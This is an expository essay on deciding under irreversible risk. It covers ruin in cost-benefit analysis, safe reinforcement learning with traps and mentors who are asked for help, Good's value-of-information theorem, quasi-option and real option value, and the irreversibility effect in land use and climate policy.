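The economists seem to be right on the narrower question of ruin, because a cost-benefit analysis can include it, as V = r/(1 − b(1 − p)) does. With b = 0.97 and a 1% hazard, this formula implies rejecting an option with a payoff of 1.2 and accepting one with a payoff of 1.4. HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems* (2021) quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who took up Peters's work, as saying instead that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses". The calculation fails when it averages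 the payoffs of a single period and leaves out the periods lost to ruin.

A long-run time average is a poor guide to this choice. Any constant hazard leads to ruin eventually, so the average reward over unlimited time is zero whether the hazard is 50% a year or one in a billion. By that measure, both options are equally bad, however large their rewards before ruin. *Menger 1934 revisited* concedes that time averages matter in practice only if there is enough time for the relevant possibilities to occur. With a hazard of one in a billion a year, there usually isn't enough time for ruin to occur.

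### Why standard learning methods assume recovery

So far the chooser has known the hazard rate. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent has to learn by trial which actions bring high rewards. Researchers often judge the agent by its regret, which is the total reward of some good reference policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) minus the agent's own total. The usual guarantee is that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of periods T, so the average regret per period approaches zero. An agent with a regret of 1,000 over a million periods has lost an average of only 0.001 per period, even if it made a thousand bad mistakes.

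This reasoning holds only if the harm from any one mistake is limited. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step. For any rule the agent follows, the two outcomes can be assigned to the actions so that it has at least an even chance of ending up in Hell. Its expected regret over T steps is then at least about T/2, which is not sublinear. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) has a similar example with one starting state and two absorbing ones.

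Researchers usually exclude such cases by assumption. They may reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, or assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (a "communicating" environment). *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) cites a classic result that worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(DSAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D, the diameter, is the time it takes to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, so it is infinite if there is a state with no way out.

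One can also measure regret by comparing the agent only with what was possible from the states it reached. This allows guarantees without assuming the agent can recover, but Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell then counts as successful, because no other action would do better there.

Shaik and Venkataraman, at Apple, tested what happens when the assumption fails. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around a table, and anything that fell off was out of reach for good. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which agents without resets got permanently stuck rose from 10% to 95%. Agents with regular resets never got stuck. To check that the task had not simply become harder, they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the agents could now retrieve them,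 and none got stuck.

In one of their tasks, which involved navigation with an inescapable trap, an agent that planned with a learned model of its surroundings eventually learned to cross the trap at high speed without being caught. But it had fallen into the trap while exploring, which does no lasting harm to a simulated robot.

### Agents that must try everything

An agent can be in danger even if its aim is much weaker than low regret. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that nobody resets and that cannot rule out any environment a computer program could simulate. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between the best value attainable from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent in a trap can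 meet this definition, because it only has to do as well as is possible from inside the trap.

Their theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, to use the word in the paper's title.

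The proof starts by supposing that the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although it keeps getting the chance. There is another possible environment that has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both. In the other environment it would keep missing that reward, and so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try, infinitely often, every course of action that it keeps getting the chance to try.

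Second, if a dangerous course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time.

The theorem sets no time limit, so it does not show that destruction comes soon. "Incapacitated" is a strong word for the other possibility. Cohen and colleagues defend it by noting that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. But a danger may also become inaccessible because somebody has permanently removed it, which would be a good outcome.

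I think the more useful lesson is that asymptotic optimality is a bad aim in a dangerous world. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He realised he might be missing something wonderful, but he never found out, and most people are content not to know.

An agent that weighs the expected benefits of exploring can also stop before it has answered every question. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown date, after which it gives 1. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop. It may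 then miss the higher reward forever, which is a reasonable risk.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The guarantee requires, among other things, that the agent's initial list of possible mentor policies includes the true one.

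In tests on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden rewards and inescapable traps, Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, however, so it could still walk into a trap after drawing the wrong conclusion from what it had seen.

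*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes survival the objective. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Low average regret would not be enough, because an average risk of 1% per round makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run.

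Access to a mentor is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an agent asks grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action. A question about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong guess in their construction can carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But if the agent asks about very few sections and guesses wrong half the time in the rest, its chance of survival is about four in a million.

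Their positive result needs two further assumptions. The first, local generalisation, is that advice about one input remains nearly as good for a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action, then for any inputs x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by a standard measure of complexity, d. Depending on the measure, the inputs may also have to be spread out to a degree σ, rather than concentrated on a few points.

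The agent mostly follows whichever policies have best matched the mentor's answers. It asks when the present input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps the remaining mistakes from being very dangerous. If each input consists of n numbers, then up to constant factors

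expected regret ≤ (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

expected questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × [(d/σ) × log T + (greatest distance between inputs)ⁿ].

These rates worsen quickly as the inputs become more complicated. For a million rounds, the powers of T are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions when n = 1, and about 0.52 and 720,000 when n = 10. A real situation usually takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

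An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. The 2025 paper with the Heaven or Hell problem extends the guarantee to total reward in Markov decision processes with unrecoverable errors. Regret here is the mentor's total reward on the mentor's path minus the agent's total reward on its own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Plaut and colleagues prove that this regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on an additive version of catastrophe regret. Both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is sublinear but close to linear when n is large.

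The paper lists several limits of its algorithm. The algorithm is too slow for practical use, and it must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. Local generalisation can also fail where the danger rises abruptly. For example, if the cancer risk jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, an agent that treated 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same could make a serious mistake.

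The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent can cause one too and still have zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application where no reliably safe mentor exists. It is hard to say who the mentor would be for a technology that nobody has used before.

### Caution with less help

A more recent paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), describes a pessimistic agent that defers to one or more mentors at random times and whenever it loses confidence that it can get rewards near the top of the range. Its regret relative to the best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of time steps, and it never takes a simple unsafe action that the mentors would never take.

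Other methods start from something already known to be safe. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent begins with a set of safe states and enters a new one only if a lower bound on the safety of a known state, minus an allowance for the distance between the two states, is high enough. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) has the agent fall back on an existing policy when a pessimistic estimate of the total cost gets too high. Both methods guarantee that the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. If δ is 1%, the chance of failure over the whole period covered is at most 1%, which is far better than a 1% chance in every period.

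*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 and can lose any amount. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can learn by limiting its actions to cases where it is sure a mistake would not be catastrophic. If every input is very unlike anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would give a positive reward, and sublinear regret is impossible.

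Near misses might help in such cases. Plaut and colleagues remark in their 2025 paper on asking for help that someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their model leaves out this kind of learning, which works only where some mistakes are bad enough to teach a lesson but still allow recovery.

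## Quasi-option value: what it is worth to wait and learn

Researchers can learn some things about a danger over time without anyone using the technology more widely. They run tests, study small samples and find mistakes in their earlier work. This learning by waiting gives the chooser in the running example a third option besides deploying now and never deploying, which is to wait and decide later.

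### The dominance argument for waiting

Suppose for now that delay has no drawbacks, so a safe technology yields 20 in total however late people deploy it. Waiting one period will show for certain whether the technology is safe.

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −60 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 20 | 0 |

Waiting dominates both of the other options, so choosing it doesn't require a probability. In general, a person who waits can copy any other plan. If the news is good, she does what she would have done anyway, and if it is bad, she can avoid the mistake.

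But the argument assumes that deploying later is worth as much as deploying now. In the running example, a safe technology yields 10 in each of two periods, so waiting one period yields 10 instead of 20 if the technology is safe, and 0 if it is dangerous. Waiting still dominates never deploying, but it doesn't dominate deploying now, which yields 10 more if the technology is safe.

Dominance can also fail when the information is unreliable, even if delay is free. Suppose an instant, free test raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous technologies but also for 25% of safe ones. Someone who deploys only after a pass will sometimes give up a safe technology worth 20 because of a false alarm. She would then have done better to deploy without the test, so the case for taking it has to rest on expected value.

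### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967 that free information is worth having. He was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains the question with Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A gambler can calculate Eclipse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride him, or from that fact and everything else the gambler knows. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer the second calculation when both may be correct.

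Good answered that an agent who maximises expected utility never lowers it by making a free observation before choosing. The observation raises expected utility if it might change the agent's choice for the better.

The imperfect test shows why. With an 80% chance that the technology is safe, the four combinations of truth and test result have these probabilities:

| Test result | Safe | Dangerous | Deploying adds | Not deploying adds |
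|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60% | 2% | 0.60 × 20 − 0.02 × 60 = 10.8 | 0 |
| Alarm | 20% | 18% | 0.20 × 20 − 0.18 × 60 = −6.8 | 0 |

Deploying without the test has an expected value of 10.8 − 6.8 = 4, as before. Taking the test first replaces the −6.8 with 0, which raises the expected value to 10.8.

The general proof makes the same replacement. Let s stand for a state, e for a result of the observation and a for an act. Then

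Σ over e of [ max over a of Σ over s of P(s and e) × u(a, s) ] ≥ max over a of [ Σ over e of Σ over s of P(s and e) × u(a, s) ].

On the left side, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right she must pick one act for all of them. She could pick that same act for every result on the left too, so the left side cannot be smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that can set a different tax regime in each American state. If it chooses the best regime for each state, total after-tax income is at least as high as under any single national regime.

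Others proved something like this before Good. Savage had included a version in *The Foundations of Statistics*, and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow point out that information is "free" only if getting it uses up no money, time or opportunities, so the theorem doesn't recommend reading everything on a subject before writing about it. It also doesn't recommend waiting in the running example, where a period of delay loses 10 if the technology is safe.

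Skyrms also explicitly assumes that the observation does not affect the state in any relevant way and that the same acts are available afterwards. He mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A safety test would have the same defect if running it could set off the harm.

The agent must also expect to learn correctly and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes his captor will make him draw the opposite conclusion from any evidence, and a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. In a more ordinary case, an organisation's managers might know they will deploy regardless of what a test finds, which leaves them no reason to pay for the test.

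The theorem fails in Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter predicts people's choices fairly well. She has already put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that the subject would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The subject can take the opaque box alone or with a transparent box holding $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, since that choice is evidence that the million is there. Now suppose the experimenter first offers a free look inside, and predicts just as accurately for people who get this offer. After looking, the subject would take both boxes whatever the opaque box held. Taking both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, so according to evidential decision theory the subject should refuse to look.

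Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves an unmarked clock. Its single hand can point in sixty directions, which we can number from 0 to 59, but a person who glances at it can place the hand only to within one step. For 60 cents, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even, or she can buy neither. Before looking, she should buy neither, because each bet has an even chance of winning. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed view that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, since if she could tell, she would work out that the hand was at 53.

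Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, where agents become more or less confident of something without learning anything for certain. For most practical decisions, the assumption to worry about is that gathering evidence has no downside.

### Waiting in a two-period model

Environmental economists came to the value of learning by studying land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed whether to develop a wild area when development can't be undone and people will later learn more about what the area was worth. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year, and Michael Hanemann explained in 1989 how this analysis relates to the value of information.

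Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, restates their model in a simple form with two periods. Let x₁ = 1 if the decision-maker develops the land in the first period and x₁ = 0 if not, and define x₂ the same way for the second period. Development is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. She is initially unsure of θ, the facts that determine costs and benefits, but learns it before the second period. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with u₂ already discounted to the present.

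Developing now leaves nothing more to decide, so its value is

V(now) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)],

where E means the expected value. If she waits and learns, she can choose the better x₂ for each possible θ:

V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

If she waits but learns nothing, she has to choose x₂ on the strength of today's expectations:

V(blind) = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)].

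The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits:

QOV = V(learn) − V(blind).

The formulas for V(learn) and V(blind) differ only in the order of "E" and "max", like the two sides of Good's inequality, so the quasi-option value cannot be negative.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why an analysis might leave out the possibility of learning. Cost-benefit analysts routinely replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values and then make the whole plan at the start, as Fisher admits he has done himself.

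*Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), works through a two-period example in which a government can preserve a forest or convert it to farmland. Preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for one period and then converting it is worth 140 in either case.

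Assume the two cases are equally likely. Someone who waits and learns will preserve the forest if it proves valuable and otherwise convert it, so V(learn) = 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. Someone who waits without learning should preserve the forest permanently, since preserving it is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190 and converting it is worth 140. The quasi-option value is 230 − 190 = 40. If converting the forest immediately were worth 200, an analyst who compared it only with permanent preservation would recommend conversion, although waiting to learn is worth 30 more.

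All of the 40 comes from the chance of learning that the forest is not worth keeping. The government would have preserved the forest without new information, so only that discovery can change its plan. Graham-Tomasi (1993) concludes in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of better research should lead to more conservation of tropical forests now, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people believed.

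The running example has the same structure, with deployment in place of development. If waiting reveals the truth, the chooser deploys a safe technology for the one remaining period and leaves a dangerous one alone:

V(learn) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If she waits and learns nothing, late deployment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so she should never deploy and V(blind) = 0. The quasi-option value is 8, but the net gain from waiting over deploying now is 8 − 4 = 4, because deploying now is worth 4.

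### Real option value

The net gain of 4 also has a name. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats an investment opportunity like a financial call option. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can choose to pay for it now or later.

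One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now is worth −1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = $600. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (−1,600 + 300 + 300/0.1)/1.1, or about $773. The freedom to wait adds about $173, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

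The real option value is the net gain from being free to postpone, compared with having to decide now or never. To write this down we need the value of never deploying:

V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

Then

real option value = max{V(now), V(learn)} − max{V(now), V(never)}.

In the running example this is max{4, 8} − max{4, 0} = 4.

Fisher argued that real option value and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. He reasoned that postponement is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something, and learning is valuable only because she can still postpone. To prove the equivalence, he subtracted the value of the best choice without learning from the value of the best choice with learning, then cancelled their common terms.

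The terms cancel only if postponing is the better choice both with and without learning. In the running example, it is better only with learning. Fisher's subtraction gives max{4, 8} − max{4, 0} = 4, while the quasi-option value is 8. Postponing is also better only with learning in the widget factory example. Postponing without learning is worth 600/1.1, or about $545, so the quasi-option value is 773 − 545, or about $227 before rounding, while the real option value is $173.

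Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that quasi-option value differs from real option value. Traeger describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who postpones, and real option value as the net value of postponing for someone who will learn.

### Changing the net-present-value rule

A project's net present value (NPV) is its expected discounted benefits minus its expected discounted costs, compared with never undertaking it. In the notation above,

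NPV = V(now) − V(never).

The usual rule is to go ahead if the net present value (NPV) is positive. In the running example, deploying now passes this test with an NPV of 4, even though waiting is worth twice as much.

To correct the rule, Traeger adds what he calls the simple option value:

SOV = V(blind) − V(never).

This is the value of being able to go ahead later even if one learns nothing in the meantime. In the running example it is zero, because deploying late without new information loses 4 in expectation. For the widget factory it is about $545, because building a year late would still be profitable on average.

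The corrected rule is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

Adding the quasi-option value to the simple option value gives V(learn) − V(never), so the rule compares V(now) with V(learn). In the running example, 4 is less than 8 + 0, so it is better to wait.

Real option value gives the same decision in fewer steps. If it is positive, one should postpone. If it is zero, one follows the ordinary rule and goes ahead if the NPV is positive.

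The numbers change with the chance of danger:

| Chance of danger | NPV of deploying now | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Deploy now |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Wait |

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the chance that the technology is dangerous is 10%, and waiting would reveal for certain whether it is, the quasi-option value is positive. But waiting and learning is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, while deploying now is worth 12, so one should deploy now.

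At 30%, the ordinary rule would reject the technology. That is correct for deploying now, but treating the rejection as final would give up the chance to deploy later if the technology proved safe. The chance to learn more can therefore justify waiting, both for optimists who would otherwise deploy now and for pessimists who would otherwise reject the technology permanently.

If p is the chance of danger, waiting forgoes an expected benefit of 10 × (1 − p) and avoids an expected harm of 60 × p. Waiting to learn the truth is therefore better than deploying now when p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. Between 14% and the break-even probability of 25%, deploying now is better than never deploying but worse than waiting.

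The result also depends on how much the decision-maker discounts the future. In an example from Traeger, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its NPV is 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. If postponing it multiplies both the cost and the payoff by a discount factor b, the simple option value is b and the quasi-option value is b/2. The decision-maker should wait if their sum, 1.5b, is greater than 1, which requires b > 2/3. With b = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35. With b = 0.5, it is worth 0.75, so she should start now, even though she would learn by waiting whether the project pays.

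Traeger thinks real option value is the more straightforward guide if one only wants a decision. The other two quantities are more useful for explaining the decision, because they separate what one gains by learning from what one gives up by waiting without learning.

We can also treat quasi-option value as a charge on irreversible action. Suppose someone knows she can deploy later but ignores what she will learn by then. At a 20% chance of danger, a charge of 8 for deploying now would turn her gain of 4 into a loss of 4, and she would wait. At 10%, the charge would be 6, and deploying now would still be worth 12 − 6 = 6 to her. That is more than the 3 she expects from deploying late, so she would rightly go ahead.

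Graham-Tomasi prefers this definition to the one based on the value of information. The two definitions agree when the choice is all or nothing, but they can differ when people can choose how much to develop. Hanemann also warns in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the paper's conclusions need modifying when the level of development can vary continuously.

### Waiting for an imperfect test

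Learning the whole truth in one period is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that waiting provides a test that catches a dangerous technology with chance d and never raises a false alarm. A chooser who waits and deploys after a pass gets 10 if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, she avoids harm with chance d and suffers the loss of 60 with chance 1 − d. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 60 = −4 + 12d.

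Deploying now is worth 4, so waiting for the test is better only if 12d > 8, or d > 2/3. The 8 is the average loss from waiting, because there is an 80% chance of losing a period worth 10. The 12d is the average loss the test prevents, because there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and the test then prevents a loss of 60 with probability d.

| Chance of catching a danger | Waiting, then deploying after a pass | Best plan after waiting | Quasi-option value | Real option value |
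|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −1 | Never deploy | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | Deploy after a pass | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 5 | Deploy after a pass | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | 8 | Deploy after a pass | 8 | 4 |

If the test catches less than a third of dangers, someone who has waited shouldn't deploy even after a pass. With one period of benefits left, deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 10/70, or about 14%. At d = 25%, a pass lowers that chance from 20% to about 16%, which is still too high. No test result can justify late deployment, so the test's quasi-option value is zero.

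A test that catches between a third and two thirds of dangers is informative but not worth a period of delay. If the same test took no time, the chooser should always use it, because deploying after a pass would then be worth 4 + 12d. Good's theorem implies this, but it does not cover tests that cause delay.

False alarms raise the standard further. The test with a 90% chance of catching a danger and a 25% false-alarm rate was worth 10.8 when it was instant. If it takes a period, waiting for it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 4.8, only slightly more than deploying now.

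How good a test has to be also depends on the chance of danger. Suppose the test gives no false alarms. At the break-even probability of 25%, waiting is justified if the test catches more than half of dangers. At 20%, it has to catch more than two thirds. At 50%, where the alternative is never to deploy, it has to catch more than five sixths to make deploying after a pass worthwhile. A weak test is most useful when the decision is close, because weak evidence can then change it.

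People who argue for delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and how likely that is to reveal a real danger, and their opponents should be able to say what would be lost by waiting.

### Mistakes about quasi-option value

As early as 1985, Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* tried to dispel some misconceptions about the concept, in reply to an article by the economist A. Myrick Freeman.

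One mistake is to count quasi-option value twice. The 8 for waiting in the running example already includes everything the chooser gains by learning, so adding a quasi-option value of 8 would wrongly put waiting at 16. Similarly, a forest's quasi-option value is not another benefit the forest provides, like timber or a habitat for birds. The OECD chapter quotes a later textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who explain that a decision-maker who plans ahead properly has no reason to calculate quasi-option value, because she already knows the best decision.

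The terms are also used inconsistently. One formula in the OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. For the running example this gives 8 − 4 = 4, which is the real option value in Traeger's terms. Readers who see a positive option value should therefore check how it was calculated. A positive real option value means one should wait, but a positive quasi-option value must still be compared with the gain from acting now.

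Quasi-option value can be zero even when a choice is irreversible and its outcome uncertain. It is zero if nobody will learn anything before the next decision, and it can be zero even if people do learn something. Graham-Tomasi finds that in his model of resource use, better information has no effect if all the possible news is good, or if all of it is bad. It matters only when different news would lead to different decisions.

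Quasi-option value doesn't require any aversion to risk, although people also sometimes mistake it for a premium that cautious people pay to avoid risk. Every figure for waiting in this section is a plain expected value, so even someone indifferent to risk should wait in the running example. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced a different "option value" in 1964. It concerns what people would pay to keep something available, such as a park they may never visit, and it depends on their attitude to risk. Fisher notes that this option value can be positive or negative.

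Estimates of how large the value is in practice are scarce and conflicting. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues asked people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for committing now instead of a year later with more information, and it came to more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents and measured what they said they would pay, so it is weak evidence about what waiting is worth.

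The calculations above also assume that the information arrives even if no one uses the technology. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, where people may have to develop some of the land to find out how much oil there is. If a technology's dangers appear only in use, people may learn nothing by waiting, and the quasi-option value of waiting is then zero.

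## When irreversibility is not a reason to wait

In the running example, waiting is worth more than deploying now because the chooser learns the truth, loses only one period of benefits, and can still deploy afterwards. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Even when they expect to know more, waiting can still be worse.

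### Better information can justify more irreversible action

The irreversibility effect is the claim that the prospect of learning more should make one less willing to take an irreversible step now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves it for all-or-nothing choices. If the irreversible step settles every later choice, later information can't change the value of taking it and can only raise the value of waiting. Anyone who would wait for poor information would therefore also wait for better information. The running example is an all-or-nothing choice.

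Many choices are matters of degree, however, and for these the effect can go the other way. Suppose a village has 100 sacks of grain at the start of winter. In spring it can sow an upper field and a lower field, each of which takes 40 sacks, but one of them will flood. Above all, the villagers want to be sure of a harvest. If they won't know which field will flood, they have to keep 80 sacks to sow both and can eat only 20. If a reliable forecast will arrive before sowing, they need to keep only 40 and can eat 60.

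Eating 60 sacks of grain is irreversible and removes the option of sowing both fields. It is still sensible, but only because the villagers will get better information from the forecast, which lets them manage with a smaller reserve.

Epstein's general condition shows which way the effect goes. Let x be the amount of early action, and let π be the probabilities that the chooser will hold once the information has arrived. J(x, π) is the highest expected value the chooser can then achieve. Its slope, Jₓ(x, π), is the value that a little more early action would add. According to Epstein's theorem:

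- if Jₓ is concave in π, better information lowers the best x (or leaves it unchanged);
- if Jₓ is convex in π, better information raises the best x (or leaves it unchanged);
- if Jₓ is neither, the answer depends on what the information is.

A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least the average of its values at those points, and convex if the reverse holds. Better information spreads out the beliefs that the chooser might end up with. Someone who now puts the chance of danger at 20% may later put it at 0% or 100%, but on average will still put it at 20%. If the value of extra early action is concave in these beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average value, so the chooser should do less of it.

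In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland now or later but can never turn a road back into a farm. An extra acre left as farmland is useful later only if the planner still wants to keep it, so its value then is zero or the expected advantage of keeping it, whichever is larger. This value is a convex function of the planner's beliefs, so the planner should leave more farmland if better information is coming, as Arrow and Fisher would have expected.

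In another of Epstein's examples, the prospect of learning can either raise or lower saving. A saver divides her wealth between spending in three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return on her remaining investment. She has a reason to save more, because she will be able to invest more wisely, and a reason to save less, because wiser investment makes her future more secure. Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes risking a given share of her wealth. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a value of 1.

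For illustration, let her wealth be 100. Money saved in the first period keeps its value, and money invested in the second either quadruples or loses three quarters, with equal chances. If she doesn't discount the future, Epstein's model implies the following spending in the first period:

| Relative risk aversion | Learning nothing beforehand | Learning the return beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
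| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |

Like the villagers, the more cautious saver spends more when given better information. The changes are small, though, even with such an erratic investment.

### The irreversibility effect in climate policy

Greenhouse gases accumulate, so today's emissions both affect later welfare directly and restrict what people can do later. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They also added learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information about climate damage was a reason to cut emissions less now.

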